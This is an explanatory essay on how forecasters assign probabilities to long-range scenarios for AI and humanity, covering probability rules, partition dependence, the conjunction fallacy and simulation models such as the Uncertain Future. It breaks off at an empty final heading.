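# Probability-Weighted Scenario Maps of the Future of AI and Humanity: How the Odds Are Assigned and How Well They Hold Up

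## What a probability-weighted scenario map contains

A probability-weighted scenario map is a list or tree of possible futures in which each case carries a probability. Philosophers, forecasters and computer scientists have drawn such maps of humanity's future over horizons from a few decades to many centuries. The same cases tend to recur: machines that surpass human intelligence, human brains copied into software, biologically enhanced people, a crowded economy in which most minds earn bare subsistence, and a catastrophe with no recovery.

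The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that arguments over nuclear waste, population policy and research funding often rest on unstated assumptions about where humanity is heading. When an author writes those assumptions down as scenarios with probabilities, other people can check and dispute them.

A single forecast covers much less than a scenario map. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century. This gives a rough probability for one event by one date, but leaves open what Good expected if the machine wasn't built. A long list of forecasts has the same gap. The futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener drew up 100 innovations for the period to 2000, and judges later rated about 45% of the forecasts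 accurate, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. So many could come true together because one coming true did not rule out the others. In a scenario map, exactly one case happens, so anyone who raises the odds of one has to lower the odds of another.

Stories about the future can show how one event might lead to another, and some organisations plan with scenarios that have no odds attached. The Millennium Project's *Very Long-Range Scenarios* (2012), from a 1999–2000 study, has six narratives of the next thousand years, with titles such as "The Great Divides" and "The Rise and Fall of the Robot Empire". But all six may be wrong, or two may partly come true, and a story alone gives no idea how much effort to set aside for it. The interactive *Singularity Possibilities Map* is closer to a weighted map. Visitors answer about 20 questions, and their answers lead them to one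 of 28 outcomes. A weighted map would instead divide each visitor's belief among all 28.

### The five recurring futures

In a *direct singularity*, or technosingularity, people design a machine intelligence that passes human ability and then improves very fast, before anyone has emulated a brain or greatly enhanced a living one. The best-known statement of the idea is *The coming technological Singularity*, by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993). The speed comes from a feedback loop that Good had already described. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that does it better than people could design an even better machine. Bostrom adds that the easiest improvements come first, so the feedback would produce this speed only if intelligence grew faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.

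*Whole-brain emulation*, which Bostrom calls uploading, means copying a human brain into software that behaves like the original. Technicians would slice and scan a preserved brain in fine detail, then reconstruct its network of neurons from the images. They would combine this network with models of how each type of neuron works and run the result on a powerful computer. With better scans and more computing power, they would need to understand less neuroscience.

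*Biological enhancement* raises human intelligence by genetic selection, gene editing, drugs or similar means. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (Beren, 2025) describes a version that relies on iterated embryo selection, in which breeders select embryos over many rounds for genes linked to high IQ. In theory this could produce people with IQs in the 300s or above, who would in effect be a successor species.

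A *Malthusian outcome* is a world where the number of minds grows until most earn only enough to keep running. *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy* applies the human version of this to the vast majority of societies before about 1800. An invention raised incomes for a while, but births then outran deaths, and *The Malthusian Trap* describes how the larger population pushed income per worker back to subsistence. Copied minds could repeat this cycle much faster, since Bostrom estimates that copying an emulation might take minutes or hours.

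An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed 95% of the world's population would not count as one, in Bostrom's terms, if the survivors could eventually rebuild.

Three of these five scenarios differ in which technology first produces minds beyond today's human level: direct singularity, emulation and biological enhancement. The other two, the Malthusian outcome and existential catastrophe, are conditions the world might end up in. Any of the three technologies could lead to either condition, so the five scenarios are not mutually exclusive.

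### What the numbers mean

The probabilities on a map are subjective, because the twenty-first century happens only once and nobody can count how often emulation comes first. Each is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a particular person expects something, given what that person knows. Bostrom calls them credences, or degrees of belief. He thinks reasons can make one set of credences more defensible than another even when no one is close to certain, and that the distant future is not always harder to predict than the near future. For example, it may be hard to guess where a traveller will be one hour into a journey but easy to name the destination, five hours away.

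Betting gives the numbers a definite meaning. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if emulation comes first and nothing otherwise. Someone equally willing to buy or sell that ticket for 10 cents gives emulation a 10% probability of coming first. Bookmakers would quote odds of 9 to 1 against, because the winner gains 90 cents on a 10-cent stake. In general, odds of *a* to *b* against an event correspond to a probability of *b*/(*a* + *b*), so 3 to 1 against means 25%.

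Real bets on these questions are awkward because nobody can collect on human extinction, and a dollar payable in 2100 is worth little to an adult today. People who need cash or dislike risk will also name prices that differ from their beliefs. For long-range cases, the bet is mostly a thought experiment, but it is useful because someone who says "quite likely" has to decide whether they mean 55% or 90%.

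### The rules the numbers must obey

Subjective probabilities are still constrained. The table shows an invented map, and its figures are not anyone's estimates. The map's horizon is 2100, so a scenario counts only if it happens by then.

| What comes first, by 2100 | Probability | Chance of a Malthusian outcome by 2100, given that case | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct singularity | 50% | 10% | 5.0% |
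| Emulation | 10% | 40% | 4.0% |
| Biological enhancement | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| None of these | 35% | 2% | 0.7% |
| Sum | 100% | (no meaningful sum) | 9.8% |

Cases that exclude one another and leave nothing out must have probabilities that sum to 1. The four in the table do because the last row is a residual case. It includes a century without any minds beyond today's human level, and also one in which designed machines pass human ability but improve only slowly. Someone who priced the four tickets at 50, 20, 10 and 35 cents would pay $1.15 for the full set. Exactly one ticket will win, and it pays $1, so they would be certain to lose 15 cents. Someone whose prices added up to less than $1 would also be certain to lose money, because they would sell the set for less than it is sure to pay out.

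The sum rule holds only for cases that exclude one another. If the mapmaker added a fifth row reading "existential catastrophe, 20%", the column would total 120%. The 20% could still be reasonable, but the new row would overlap with an existing one, since a direct singularity could end in catastrophe.

The second rule is that the probability of two things both happening equals the probability of one multiplied by the conditional probability of the other, meaning its probability assuming the first is true. In the emulation row, 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04. The tickets show why this rule must hold. With 4 cents, a bettor can buy four tenths of a ticket on emulation, which pays 40 cents if emulation comes first. Those 40 cents then buy a full ticket on a Malthusian outcome at the price that applies in that case. The bettor gets a dollar if both things happen and nothing otherwise, so a ticket on the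 pair is worth 4 cents.

Longer chains work the same way. Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, breaks Vinge's argument into three steps: people build computers of at least human intelligence, say within 100 years; those computers rapidly and repeatedly make themselves more intelligent; and the result changes the world beyond recognition. A reader who gave each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps had happened, would give the whole sequence a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, chance.

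A scenario is therefore never more likely than a broader one that includes it. "Emulation comes first and a Malthusian economy follows" is one way for emulation to come first, so its probability (4%) cannot exceed the probability that emulation comes first (10%). Someone who priced the narrower ticket at 12 cents and the broader one at 10 could buy the first, sell the second, and lose at least 2 cents whatever happened. People easily break this rule when they think in stories, because each added detail makes a story more vivid but also gives it another way to be false.

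In the right-hand column, the probabilities of the different ways of reaching a Malthusian outcome add up to 9.8%. A journalist could correctly quote 40%, 4% or 9.8% from the table, but each is the probability of a different proposition.

### From lists of routes to lists with odds

The early maps did not assign probabilities to their scenarios. In 1993 Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence: individual computers, large computer networks together with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He thought the first three depended largely on better hardware, and he forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, by 2023, based on the steady trend in hardware. A comment in an annotated copy of the essay adds that the biological route also depends indirectly on hardware. Vinge dated the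 event as a whole but gave no odds for the separate routes. Bostrom later noticed that the list left out uploading, which many later writers treat as a main contender. Its omission by an informed author who listed routes with care is a good argument for including a residual case.

Bostrom's own scheme sorts futures by where humanity ends up. It has four families.

*Extinction* here means dying out without a successor, within a period he sets for definiteness at a hundred thousand years.

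*Recurrent collapse* is an endless cycle in which civilisation falls and recovers. Bostrom finds it hard to explain, because the cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but too weak to drive humanity extinct.

*Plateau* covers a world that stays near its present level, or rises somewhat higher and then stops for good. He doubts the first version because it would mean that humanity reached its final condition during a time of exceptionally fast change. A deliberate halt could explain it only if the halt were worldwide and lasted tens of thousands of years.

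*Posthumanity* is a condition radically different from the human one in, for example, population size, life expectancy or control over sensory experience. A civilisation might reach it abruptly through a singularity or gradually through growth.

Bostrom calls the plateau relatively unlikely but assigns no probability to any of the four families. These families also divide the future differently from the five cases defined earlier. A direct singularity, a world of emulations and a Malthusian economy of copied minds would all normally count as posthumanity, so his scheme groups together most of the outcomes that a first-arrival map is meant to distinguish. Existential catastrophe is broader than his first family because it includes futures in which people survive but their prospects are permanently ruined.

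By then, people had already estimated the odds of one branch, catastrophe. The philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 30% chance of failing to survive the next five centuries. The astronomer Martin Rees, according to Bostrom, put the odds of surviving the twenty-first century at no better than 50%. Bostrom (2002) had earlier judged in *Existential Risks* that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential catastrophe, with no time limit, below 25%. Odds for whole sets of branches came later, including those from the Uncertain Future, a 2009 web model that calculated results from its users' estimates.

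Other authors leave the weights to the reader. *60+ Possible Futures* asks readers how much probability they put on each entry, and accepts new entries that seem at least 0.01% likely and do not substantially overlap with existing ones. Kokotajlo's *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* lists developments that might precede artificial general intelligence, and he and Asya Bergal built a button that draws a random future from the probabilities a user enters. Kokotajlo calls the tool very crude, but when he tried it, the futures were so wild that he decided his own credences were probably too high. He had not noticed this from reading the percentages. Thirty developments at 20% each look modest individually, but on average six of them occur in each draw.

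### Questions to put to any map

Before comparing two maps' figures, a reader needs to know which cases each map covers, by what date, what conditions the figures assume, and what evidence they are based on.

Each case needs wording precise enough that people could later agree whether it had happened. Kahn and Wiener's forecast of "new techniques for keeping physically fit" is too vague, because almost any new exercise routine would fulfill it. The list of cases also has to cover every possible outcome. In *Five Worlds of AI*, the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak describe five futures, but they say that they chose extremes and that the world may end up in a mixture. The five worlds are useful reference points, but anyone who wanted to put odds on them would first have to add a case for all other outcomes and decide where the mixtures belong.

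The period a probability covers can change its meaning. Leslie's 30% covers five centuries. Spread evenly, it comes to about 7% a century, roughly a seventh of the 50% risk that Bostrom attributes to Rees for one century. The length of the period also affects how probability is divided among scenarios. Bostrom observes that the chance of humanity having gone extinct can only rise as the period lengthens, while recurrent collapse becomes ever less likely to continue. If each cycle of collapse and recovery had a 10% chance of being the last, the pattern would have about a 12% chance of lasting through twenty cycles and about a 0.5% chance of lasting through fifty.

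Conditions are easier to miss because authors often don't emphasize them. Bostrom's "Technological Completion Conjecture" holds that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease. Someone who accepts this might give posthumanity a 90% chance if the effort continues, and give the effort a 70% chance of continuing. If posthumanity is impossible without that effort, its unconditional probability is 63%, so a map that lists 90% without the condition misstates that person's view.

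The evidence behind these figures varies a good deal. Vinge extrapolated a trend in hardware. Leslie relied partly on the disputed Doomsday argument, which draws conclusions about how long humanity has left from a person's place in the order of all human births. Bostrom suspects that scholars who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them, so published odds may be higher than those of equally informed people who haven't written one.

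## Dividing the future into cases that can carry odds

A mapmaker has to define the cases before anyone gives a number, because a probability means nothing without a defined case. In the invented table above, moving slowly improving machines from the residual row to the first row would require changing the probabilities of both rows, even though nobody had learned anything new about the world.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for estimating catastrophic harm from advanced AI, states this requirement formally. A probability measure needs mutually exclusive events that someone can describe. The paper notes that medicine took over a century to develop the vocabulary and reporting systems needed to count drug side effects. The long-range future has no agreed vocabulary, so people who make scenario maps mostly draw up their own lists of events.

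### Which technology comes first

In an early list, *Outline of possible Singularity scenarios (that are not completely disastrous)*, Wei Dai (2011) imagined the futures in which humanity or its values outlive the singularity, traced back how each came about, and sorted them by what arrives first. In "uploading first", brains are emulated on computers. In "intelligence amplification first", people become much more intelligent through genetics, drugs or direct links between brain and computer. In "code first", programmers write an artificial intelligence from scratch.

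Dai's outline lists scenarios that seemed to have a non-negligible chance, but it gives no odds. Because it leaves out complete disasters, any odds a reader adds are conditional on avoiding one.

The three main branches subdivide in different ways. Under uploading, Dai listed three cases: uploads make themselves superintelligent (or build a friendly AI) and then take over the world, uploads take it over first by acting together as a "superorganism", or uploads compete with one another. If defined a little more precisely, each case could be given a probability. Under code first, Dai instead listed four questions: how large the project is, from a small organisation to an international effort; how secret it is; whether its builders planned the good result or it emerged some other way; and whether one project races ahead or several compete. A single project could be national, secret, carefully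 planned and far ahead of its rivals, so "national" and "secret" are not alternatives and their probabilities need not sum to any particular total. The combinations of answers do exclude one another, and there are 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 of them if secrecy has just two values.

One reader soon pointed out that competing uploads might later give way to a singleton (a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level) or to an explosively improving AI, and Dai added both possibilities. Another commenter raised a more serious objection to the main branches, arguing that amplification and machine intelligence are complementary, since the most important way of augmenting people will be to let machines process what they perceive and carry out what they decide. On this view, the two develop together, so it makes little sense to ask which comes first.

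Dai answered with a test based on when pure machine intelligences overtake augmented humans in aggregate intelligence, power or wealth. If this happens at a level well above that of today's humans, amplification came first. Otherwise uploading or code came first, depending on the kind of machine. Dai added the word "aggregate" after realising that comparing one machine with one person was not much use. The commenter objected that a human with a robot army works much like a robot army without the human, so the crossing point lies far in the future and would be hard to measure.

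Both had a point. Technologies that help each other can still arrive decades apart, and Dai mentioned that roughly unaltered humans might write, or stumble on, a self-improving AI. But "well above" and "total power" are too vague to settle a bet. Dai conceded that some futures would be hard to assign to a single case and added a fourth for the simultaneous development of amplification and AI. This helps if the mapmaker defines "simultaneous". The fourth case might deserve a few per cent if the word means within one year, but it could take most of the probability from the other three if it means within twenty.

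### Futures that overlap

*60+ Possible Futures*, compiled in 2023, is much longer, with 73 entries in eight categories. It calls for a probability for each entry, but many entries could come true together. "Slow take-off AI" describes a speed, "Democratic AI" a way of making decisions, and "Human retirement" an economy. In a single world, AI could develop over several decades, put its policy proposals to a popular vote and take over all paid work. A reader who thinks that world is 30% likely has no good way to record it, because entering 30% for all three entries counts the same world three times and entering 10% for each understates all three. The list is also meant to offer futures to aim for, and the overlap does no harm to that use.

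One commenter read the probabilities as proportions of a mixture and suggested a hybrid, "Accelerated Symbiosis", in which AI and human enhancement develop side by side. The suggestion resembles the objection to Dai's outline, and the hybrid is a reasonable candidate for a case. But someone who puts 60% on one future and 40% on another expects one or the other to happen, not a mixture of the two. Anyone who expects a mixture needs to add it as a separate case and describe what it contains.

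A sequence of questions can prevent overlap between cases. Two outcomes in the *Singularity Possibilities Map* may have similar titles, but no set of answers leads to both. A mapmaker using this method would define each case by the answers that lead to it, not by its title.

### A grid of first arrivals and lasting outcomes

Much of the overlap comes from mixing the question of which technology arrives first with the question of what condition the world settles into. Dai's main branches address the first question. Most of the 73 futures address the second, though "The Age of Em", in which a large part of the population lives as emulations, touches on both. A grid can separate the questions by using rows for one and columns for the other. The figures below are invented.

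| What comes first, by 2100 | Catastrophe | Malthusian | Other | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed machine intelligence | 12% | 6% | 42% | 60% |
| Emulation | 1% | 4% | 5% | 10% |
| Enhancement | 0.5% | 0.5% | 4% | 5% |
| None of these | 2.5% | 0.5% | 22% | 25% |
| Column total | 16% | 11% | 73% | 100% |

The first technology to arrive determines the row in the grid, even if another follows a month later. The first row includes machines that improve slowly, so it has 60% here, compared with 50% for direct singularity in the earlier table. A pandemic that wiped out humanity before any of the three technologies arrived would belong in the bottom row, under catastrophe. The columns show the condition the world has settled into by the end of 2100, and "other" includes worlds that have not settled. Since people disagree about whether a Malthusian world is a catastrophe, a world that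 meets both definitions goes under catastrophe.

The row totals show a 10% chance that emulation comes first, whatever follows, and the column totals show a 16% chance of catastrophe, whatever came before. Dividing a cell by its row or column total gives a conditional probability, and the two results are easy to confuse. If designed machine intelligence comes first, the chance of catastrophe is 12/60, or 20%. The chance that designed machines came first, given a catastrophe, is 12/16, or 75%.

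Two separate lists, one of arrivals and one of outcomes, would give the grid's totals but not its individual cells, because many different grids have the same totals. If the arrival had no bearing on the outcome, emulation followed by a Malthusian world would have a probability of 10% × 11%, or 1.1%. The grid has 4%, reflecting an assumption that minds which are cheap to copy make a crowded economy more likely. Somebody has to supply that judgement, since it can't be derived from the totals. This makes the grid more work to fill in. Given that the probabilities must sum to 100%, it requires eleven independent numbers, compared with five for the two lists.

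### How the list changes people's answers

Even a list of clear and mutually exclusive cases can distort the odds. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which psychologists asked different people about the same events, divided in different ways.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), used diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. One diagram showed why a car might not start, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cars that would not start and divided them among the seven branches. Another group of mechanics saw the diagram with three branches removed. They should have put all the cars from the missing branches under "all other problems", but they put only half of them there and assigned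 the rest to the other branches still shown. Non-mechanics made a much larger error.

If a reader in 1993 had put odds on Vinge's four routes and on a residual case, "some other route", which would have had to cover uploading, the fault-tree result suggests that they would have given the residual case too low a probability. In an experiment reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased than people who knew less, but they still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches.

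*Fault Trees* also includes a test of the opposite change. People judged a branch more important when the experimenters split it into two separate branches. Adding detail to the whole diagram had only small effects.

Tversky and Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994), offered a general account. On their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some support, *s*, which is roughly the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. The judged probability of A as against B is

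*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

Unpacking a description into its parts tends to increase its support, because the parts bring to mind evidence that the general description did not. Suppose a reader gives "catastrophe" a support of 2 and "no catastrophe" a support of 8, and so judges the probability of catastrophe to be 2/10, or 20%. Asked instead about "a catastrophe from war, disease, machines or anything else", the reader might give it a support of 4, which raises the probability to 4/12, or 33%. Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. If a list of good futures raised the support for "no catastrophe" from 8 to 12, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 2/14, or 14%.

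According to Tversky and Koehler's support theory, the probabilities people assign to an event and its opposite sum to 100%. But when people judge three or more exclusive cases separately, the total tends to exceed 100%. Tversky and Koehler found that the excess was smaller when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities. This is a reason to ask forecasters how many of 100 imagined futures would contain each case.

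In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) proposed an additional, simpler cause. They argued that people start by dividing the probability equally among the cases they are given, so that each of *n* cases gets 1/*n* (the "ignorance prior"), and then adjust too little for what they know. As a result, a case's probability changes with how the list is divided, a bias called partition dependence.

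One of their experiments separated the two accounts. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, describe it in a review of this research. The event was that a school other than Wharton would be the next to top *Business Week*'s ranking of business schools. Rewording this as "Chicago or Harvard or Kellogg or Stanford or another school other than Wharton" did not raise its probability. Giving each of those schools its own branch did. For a mapmaker this is an encouraging result, since it suggests that a case can have a full description without much distortion as long as it stays on one line. (Vivid detail can still make a case seem too likely, an error called the conjunction fallacy.)

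Specialists make the same mistake. Fox and Clemen asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, whose field includes assessing probabilities, how likely different membership totals were for the society in five years. Half were given five ranges, with "more than 1,000" as a single range. The other half were given five ranges, four of them above 1,000. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

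Knowledge of the subject also affects how much the choice of ranges shifts the odds. Business students estimated the probability that each of two stock indexes would end the year in each of four ranges. The typical student said they knew nothing about the Jakarta index. Their median probability of a close at 4,000 or below was 25% when one range covered those values and 75% when three did, exactly what an equal split among the four ranges would give. For the NASDAQ, which the students knew much better, the corresponding figures were 25% and 50%.

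More recent work supports the effect but suggests that it can be weaker. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated a set of related experiments with 603 Americans, varying the wording of a question so that it brought to mind either two possibilities or many. The median probability was about 24% when they asked whether Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week, and 15% when they asked whether the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. In the original experiment, with students in Chicago, the medians were 30% and 15%. The new experiment also found a clear difference in a question about a job applicant (70% against 50%), but no reliable difference in a question about a company, and none when people chose between bets. These results do not show how much the effect of splitting a case would shrink in a new sample, because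 rewording a question is a milder change than adding lines to a list.

### Splitting one case into three

A simple model shows what these biases could do to a scenario map. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, a paper on reducing partition dependence, treats a judged probability as a mixture of a person's support for an event and a prior belief that ignores it. If *p* is what the person would say without the bias, *k* is the number of lines the case occupies, *n* is the number of lines on the list and *w* is the weight on an equal split, then

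judged probability = (1 − *w*) × *p* + *w* × *k*/*n*.

The median answers in the experiments give rough estimates of *w*. For the Decision Analysis Society, the change of list raised the equal share of "more than 1,000" from one fifth to four fifths, or 60 percentage points, while the median answer rose by 15 points. The weight is therefore 15/60, or 25%. The same calculation gives 50% for the NASDAQ and 100% for Jakarta.

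Suppose that, without the bias, a person would give emulation a 10% chance of coming first. On a list like the grid's rows, emulation is one of four lines. If the mapmaker replaces that line with Dai's three uploading cases, emulation takes up three of six lines.

| Weight on an equal split | Emulation as one line of four | Emulation as three lines of six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 25%, as for the society's membership | 13.75% | 20% |
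| 50%, as for the NASDAQ | 17.5% | 30% |
| 100%, as for the Jakarta index | 25% | 50% |

At the level of bias found among the decision analysts, the split raises emulation's total from about 14% to 20%. At the level found among the business students who made estimates about the NASDAQ, the total rises from 17.5% to 30%. Nobody knows which weight applies to questions about the next century. The students could look up how the NASDAQ had closed in earlier years, but people who estimate the odds of emulation have no such record, so a high weight seems plausible for most of them. Someone who has thought about the question for years may be less affected.

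The 73 futures provide a larger example. Artificial general intelligence is absent from 22 of them, so a reader who spread probability equally over the entries would give such futures 30%. Those 22 entries fill four of the eight categories, so spreading probability equally over the categories would give them 50%. The futures in which AI arrives, people survive and life stays "somewhat normal" would fall from 32% (23 of 73 entries) to 12.5% (one of eight categories). Few readers would spread probability so evenly, but the number of entries the compiler happened to think of under each heading would still influence their odds.

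### Reducing the distortion

The easiest check is to add up the probabilities. If a person has judged each case separately and the total is 130%, either some of the cases overlap or the person has overrated several of them. Scaling every figure down so that the total is 100% hides the problem, because a case whose probability was inflated by being split into several will still be too high relative to the others. It is better for the person to revisit each case and decide which figures to lower.

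Answers can sum to 100% and still be biased. The table of splits assumes that they do on both lists, yet the probability of emulation still doubles in the Jakarta row. To detect this bias, the mapmaker has to put the same event on at least two lists. With the grid, the mapmaker can ask for the probability of catastrophe directly, as a yes-or-no question, and compare the answer with the sum of the four catastrophe cells. Another version might list emulation once on one list and three times on the other. It is best to give the lists to different people, as Fox and Clemen did with the decision analysts, because someone who sees both may repeat the earlier answer.

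If the answers differ, the gap indicates how much the list is influencing them. Suppose one group gives emulation 14% when it is one line of four, and a similar group gives it 20% when it is three lines of six. Under the model, the weight is 24% and the underlying probability is about 10.5%. The decimal place is not meaningful, but the estimate is lower than both answers, so averaging them would not have removed the bias. Publishing both lists with both sets of answers lets readers make this correction themselves.

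The choice of cases also matters. In the model, an equal split does no harm when the cases are about equally likely, so it makes sense to divide the likely cases and merge the very unlikely ones. This is somewhat circular, since the mapmaker needs a rough idea of the odds before listing the cases, but even a rough idea would rule out a list with one case for designed machines and three for emulation.

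The residual case needs separate attention because people tend to underrate it. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those someone has imagined, and those nobody has imagined. Writing new scenarios moves events from the unimagined group to the imagined one. A map's residual row has to cover everything nobody has imagined, plus whatever the mapmaker knew about but left out. Naming some of its contents may help. For instance, a commenter on Dai's outline proposed that people might scatter through space at nearly the speed of light before any singularity, so that no disaster could reach them all.

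Earlier lists are another guide to the size of the residual. Like Vinge, Dai at first left out a case that later seemed important. Two lists are a very small sample, but they make a residual of 1% or 2% hard to defend for a map that has had no outside readers. Carpenter and colleagues doubt that probabilities mean much when nobody can enumerate the outcomes. For their purposes this is a serious difficulty, because an insurer cannot estimate the losses from an event that nobody can describe. A bet on the residual row doesn't require anyone to describe the event in advance, because people in 2100 could settle it by checking whether any of the listed cases had happened.

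## Working out odds from chains, trees and simulations

Once the cases are clearly defined, each one needs a probability. Few people have a considered figure for "a direct singularity by 2100", so most authors break the question into parts that are easier to judge and calculate the answer from those. Some multiply three numbers together, while others run a computer model with many interacting variables.

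### A chain of three numbers

The three-step argument that Nielsen drew from Vinge is about as simple as the method gets. Call the steps A (human-level computers within 100 years), B (rapid, repeated self-improvement) and C (a world changed beyond recognition). On this account C can happen only if B does, and B only if A does, so

*p*(C) = *p*(C|B) × *p*(B|A) × *p*(A),

where *p*(B|A) is the conditional probability of B given A.

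Nielsen asks which values a reasonable person could hold, rather than arguing for particular ones. He rules out the extremes because a very high or very low probability implies an understanding of intelligence that nobody yet has. Giving A only 1% would require a deep insight into how human thought differs from what computers do, while giving it 99% would require ruling out both an unknown engineering obstacle and a major regression of civilisation. Nielsen thinks the regression alone has a probability of at least a few per cent. He also cites a 1960 experiment in which people who felt 100% certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time.

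| Step | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% to 90% | 20% to 80% |
| B, given A | 10% to 90% | 20% to 80% |
| C, given B | 20% to 90% | 30% to 80% |
| All three | 0.2% to 73% | 1.2% to 51% |

The top of the widest range for the product is more than 350 times the bottom, although no single step varies by more than a factor of nine. Only someone who chooses the lowest allowed probability for all three steps gets 0.2%. Nielsen concludes that anyone without a carefully argued reason to dismiss the singularity has to treat it as a serious possibility. That seems fair, but the calculation gives no reason to prefer 5% to 40%.

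One of Nielsen's readers noticed that the range also depends on the number of steps. Somebody could, for example, insert a step between B and C in which the machines care about the physical world rather than retreating into virtual worlds of their own. Nielsen replied that the extra step changes nothing, because the probabilities of the two smaller steps must multiply to the old *p*(C|B). The reader accepted the identity but pointed out that people don't assign probabilities that way. Anyone who allowed each of the two steps 20% to 90% would get 4% to 81% for the pair, where Nielsen had 20% to 90%. This resembles partition dependence, but in a chain instead of a list. To stay consistent, someone who thinks *p*(C|B) is 50% and splits it into two equally likely steps has to give each about 71%.

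### Trees and simulations

Another reader suggested that C might not need B. Human-level machines might transform the world without becoming much more intelligent, because people could copy them like any other software and run them faster. In that case Nielsen's product is the probability that A, B and C all happen, which is lower than the probability of C.

A tree solves this by giving every question a branch for each answer. Suppose each of the three steps in the chain has a probability of 50%, so their product is 12.5%. If C also has a 20% chance when A happens without B, that branch adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 5%, and C's total rises to 17.5%. The interactive *Map of AI Futures* is a flowchart that works this way. Visitors set the conditional probabilities, and charts show the resulting odds of good, ambiguous and existentially bad outcomes.

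Yes-or-no branches are a poor fit for quantities that can take many values, such as computer speed. The Uncertain Future, the 2009 web model, uses probability distributions instead. In the model, as Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) describe it in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, users draw a separate curve for each of several beliefs, including how long Moore's law (the steady exponential improvement of computer chips) will continue and how much computation a model of the brain requires. They also estimate the chance of a nuclear war or other major disruption, and the chance that people will enhance human intelligence enough to speed up science. According to the site's introduction, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, the questionnaire is meant to predict the user's next sixty years.

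The program combines these beliefs in a continuous-time Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which directly influence others, plus a rule for how likely each variable's values are given the variables that point to it. In the continuous-time version, a variable can change at any moment, at a rate that depends on the current state of the others. For example, a war in 2040 could slow research from then on.

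A much cruder, invented model shows how this works. Suppose growth in computing power is equally likely to stop early or late, and a brain model is equally likely to need a small, medium or large amount of computation. Computers can handle only the small amount if growth stops early, but the small or medium amount if it stops late. They are therefore powerful enough in three of the six equally likely combinations, so the chance of being able to run the brain model is 50%. A separate 20% risk of a war that ends the research lowers it to 40%. The user never has to estimate the 40% directly. The probability of any one of the six combinations occurring without a war is only about 13%.

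Rayhawk and colleagues found something similar among many of their users, though they don't say how many. These users' "mainline" story of how the future would go turned out to have less than half of their own total probability. This is unsurprising, because a person who is 80% confident about each of five unrelated matters should expect to be right about all five only 33% of the time. The mainline story can still be the most likely single story, but it is a mistake to plan as though it were more likely than all the others combined.

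The separate questions also help two people who disagree about AI find out which belief causes the disagreement. The site lists experts' views beside each question, so someone who knows nothing about nuclear risk can borrow a figure. Users could change the net's inputs, but the designers had fixed how its parts affected one another, and Rayhawk and colleagues call it an early trial with many simplifications. Later work has modelled single questions in more detail. Anders Sandberg simulated the arrival of brain emulation, and the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, offers an interactive model of AI's future and publishes its members' distributions for when AIs will fully automate software engineering.

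### Stories that seem too likely

All these methods start from human judgements, and people judge sequences of events badly. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The averages (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Rating a combination of events as more likely than one of those events alone is an error called the conjunction fallacy.

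Tversky and Kahneman think this happens because people find it more natural to ask how likely an effect is given its cause, and this higher figure raises their answer. If an invasion has a 1% chance and would lead to a suspension 40% of the time, the probability of both is 0.4%, but people think of the 40%.

Anyone who accepts the 0.4% has to give the suspension at least 0.4% as well. The forecasters who saw no mention of Poland gave it 0.14%, perhaps because few of them thought of an invasion. The two averages are inconsistent, but the experiment doesn't show which one was wrong. On a scenario map, the figure for a vivid case may likewise be too high, or the figure for the plainer case that contains it may be too low.

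Seeing both descriptions together often doesn't stop people from judging the narrower one more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice, and asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option. When another group chose which statement to bet on for an imagined $10, 56% also chose the feminist bank teller. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better on a version with rating scales, but 36% of them still made the error. Estimating the narrow cases and adding them up to get the broad one is safer.

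### The dispute over many-step arguments

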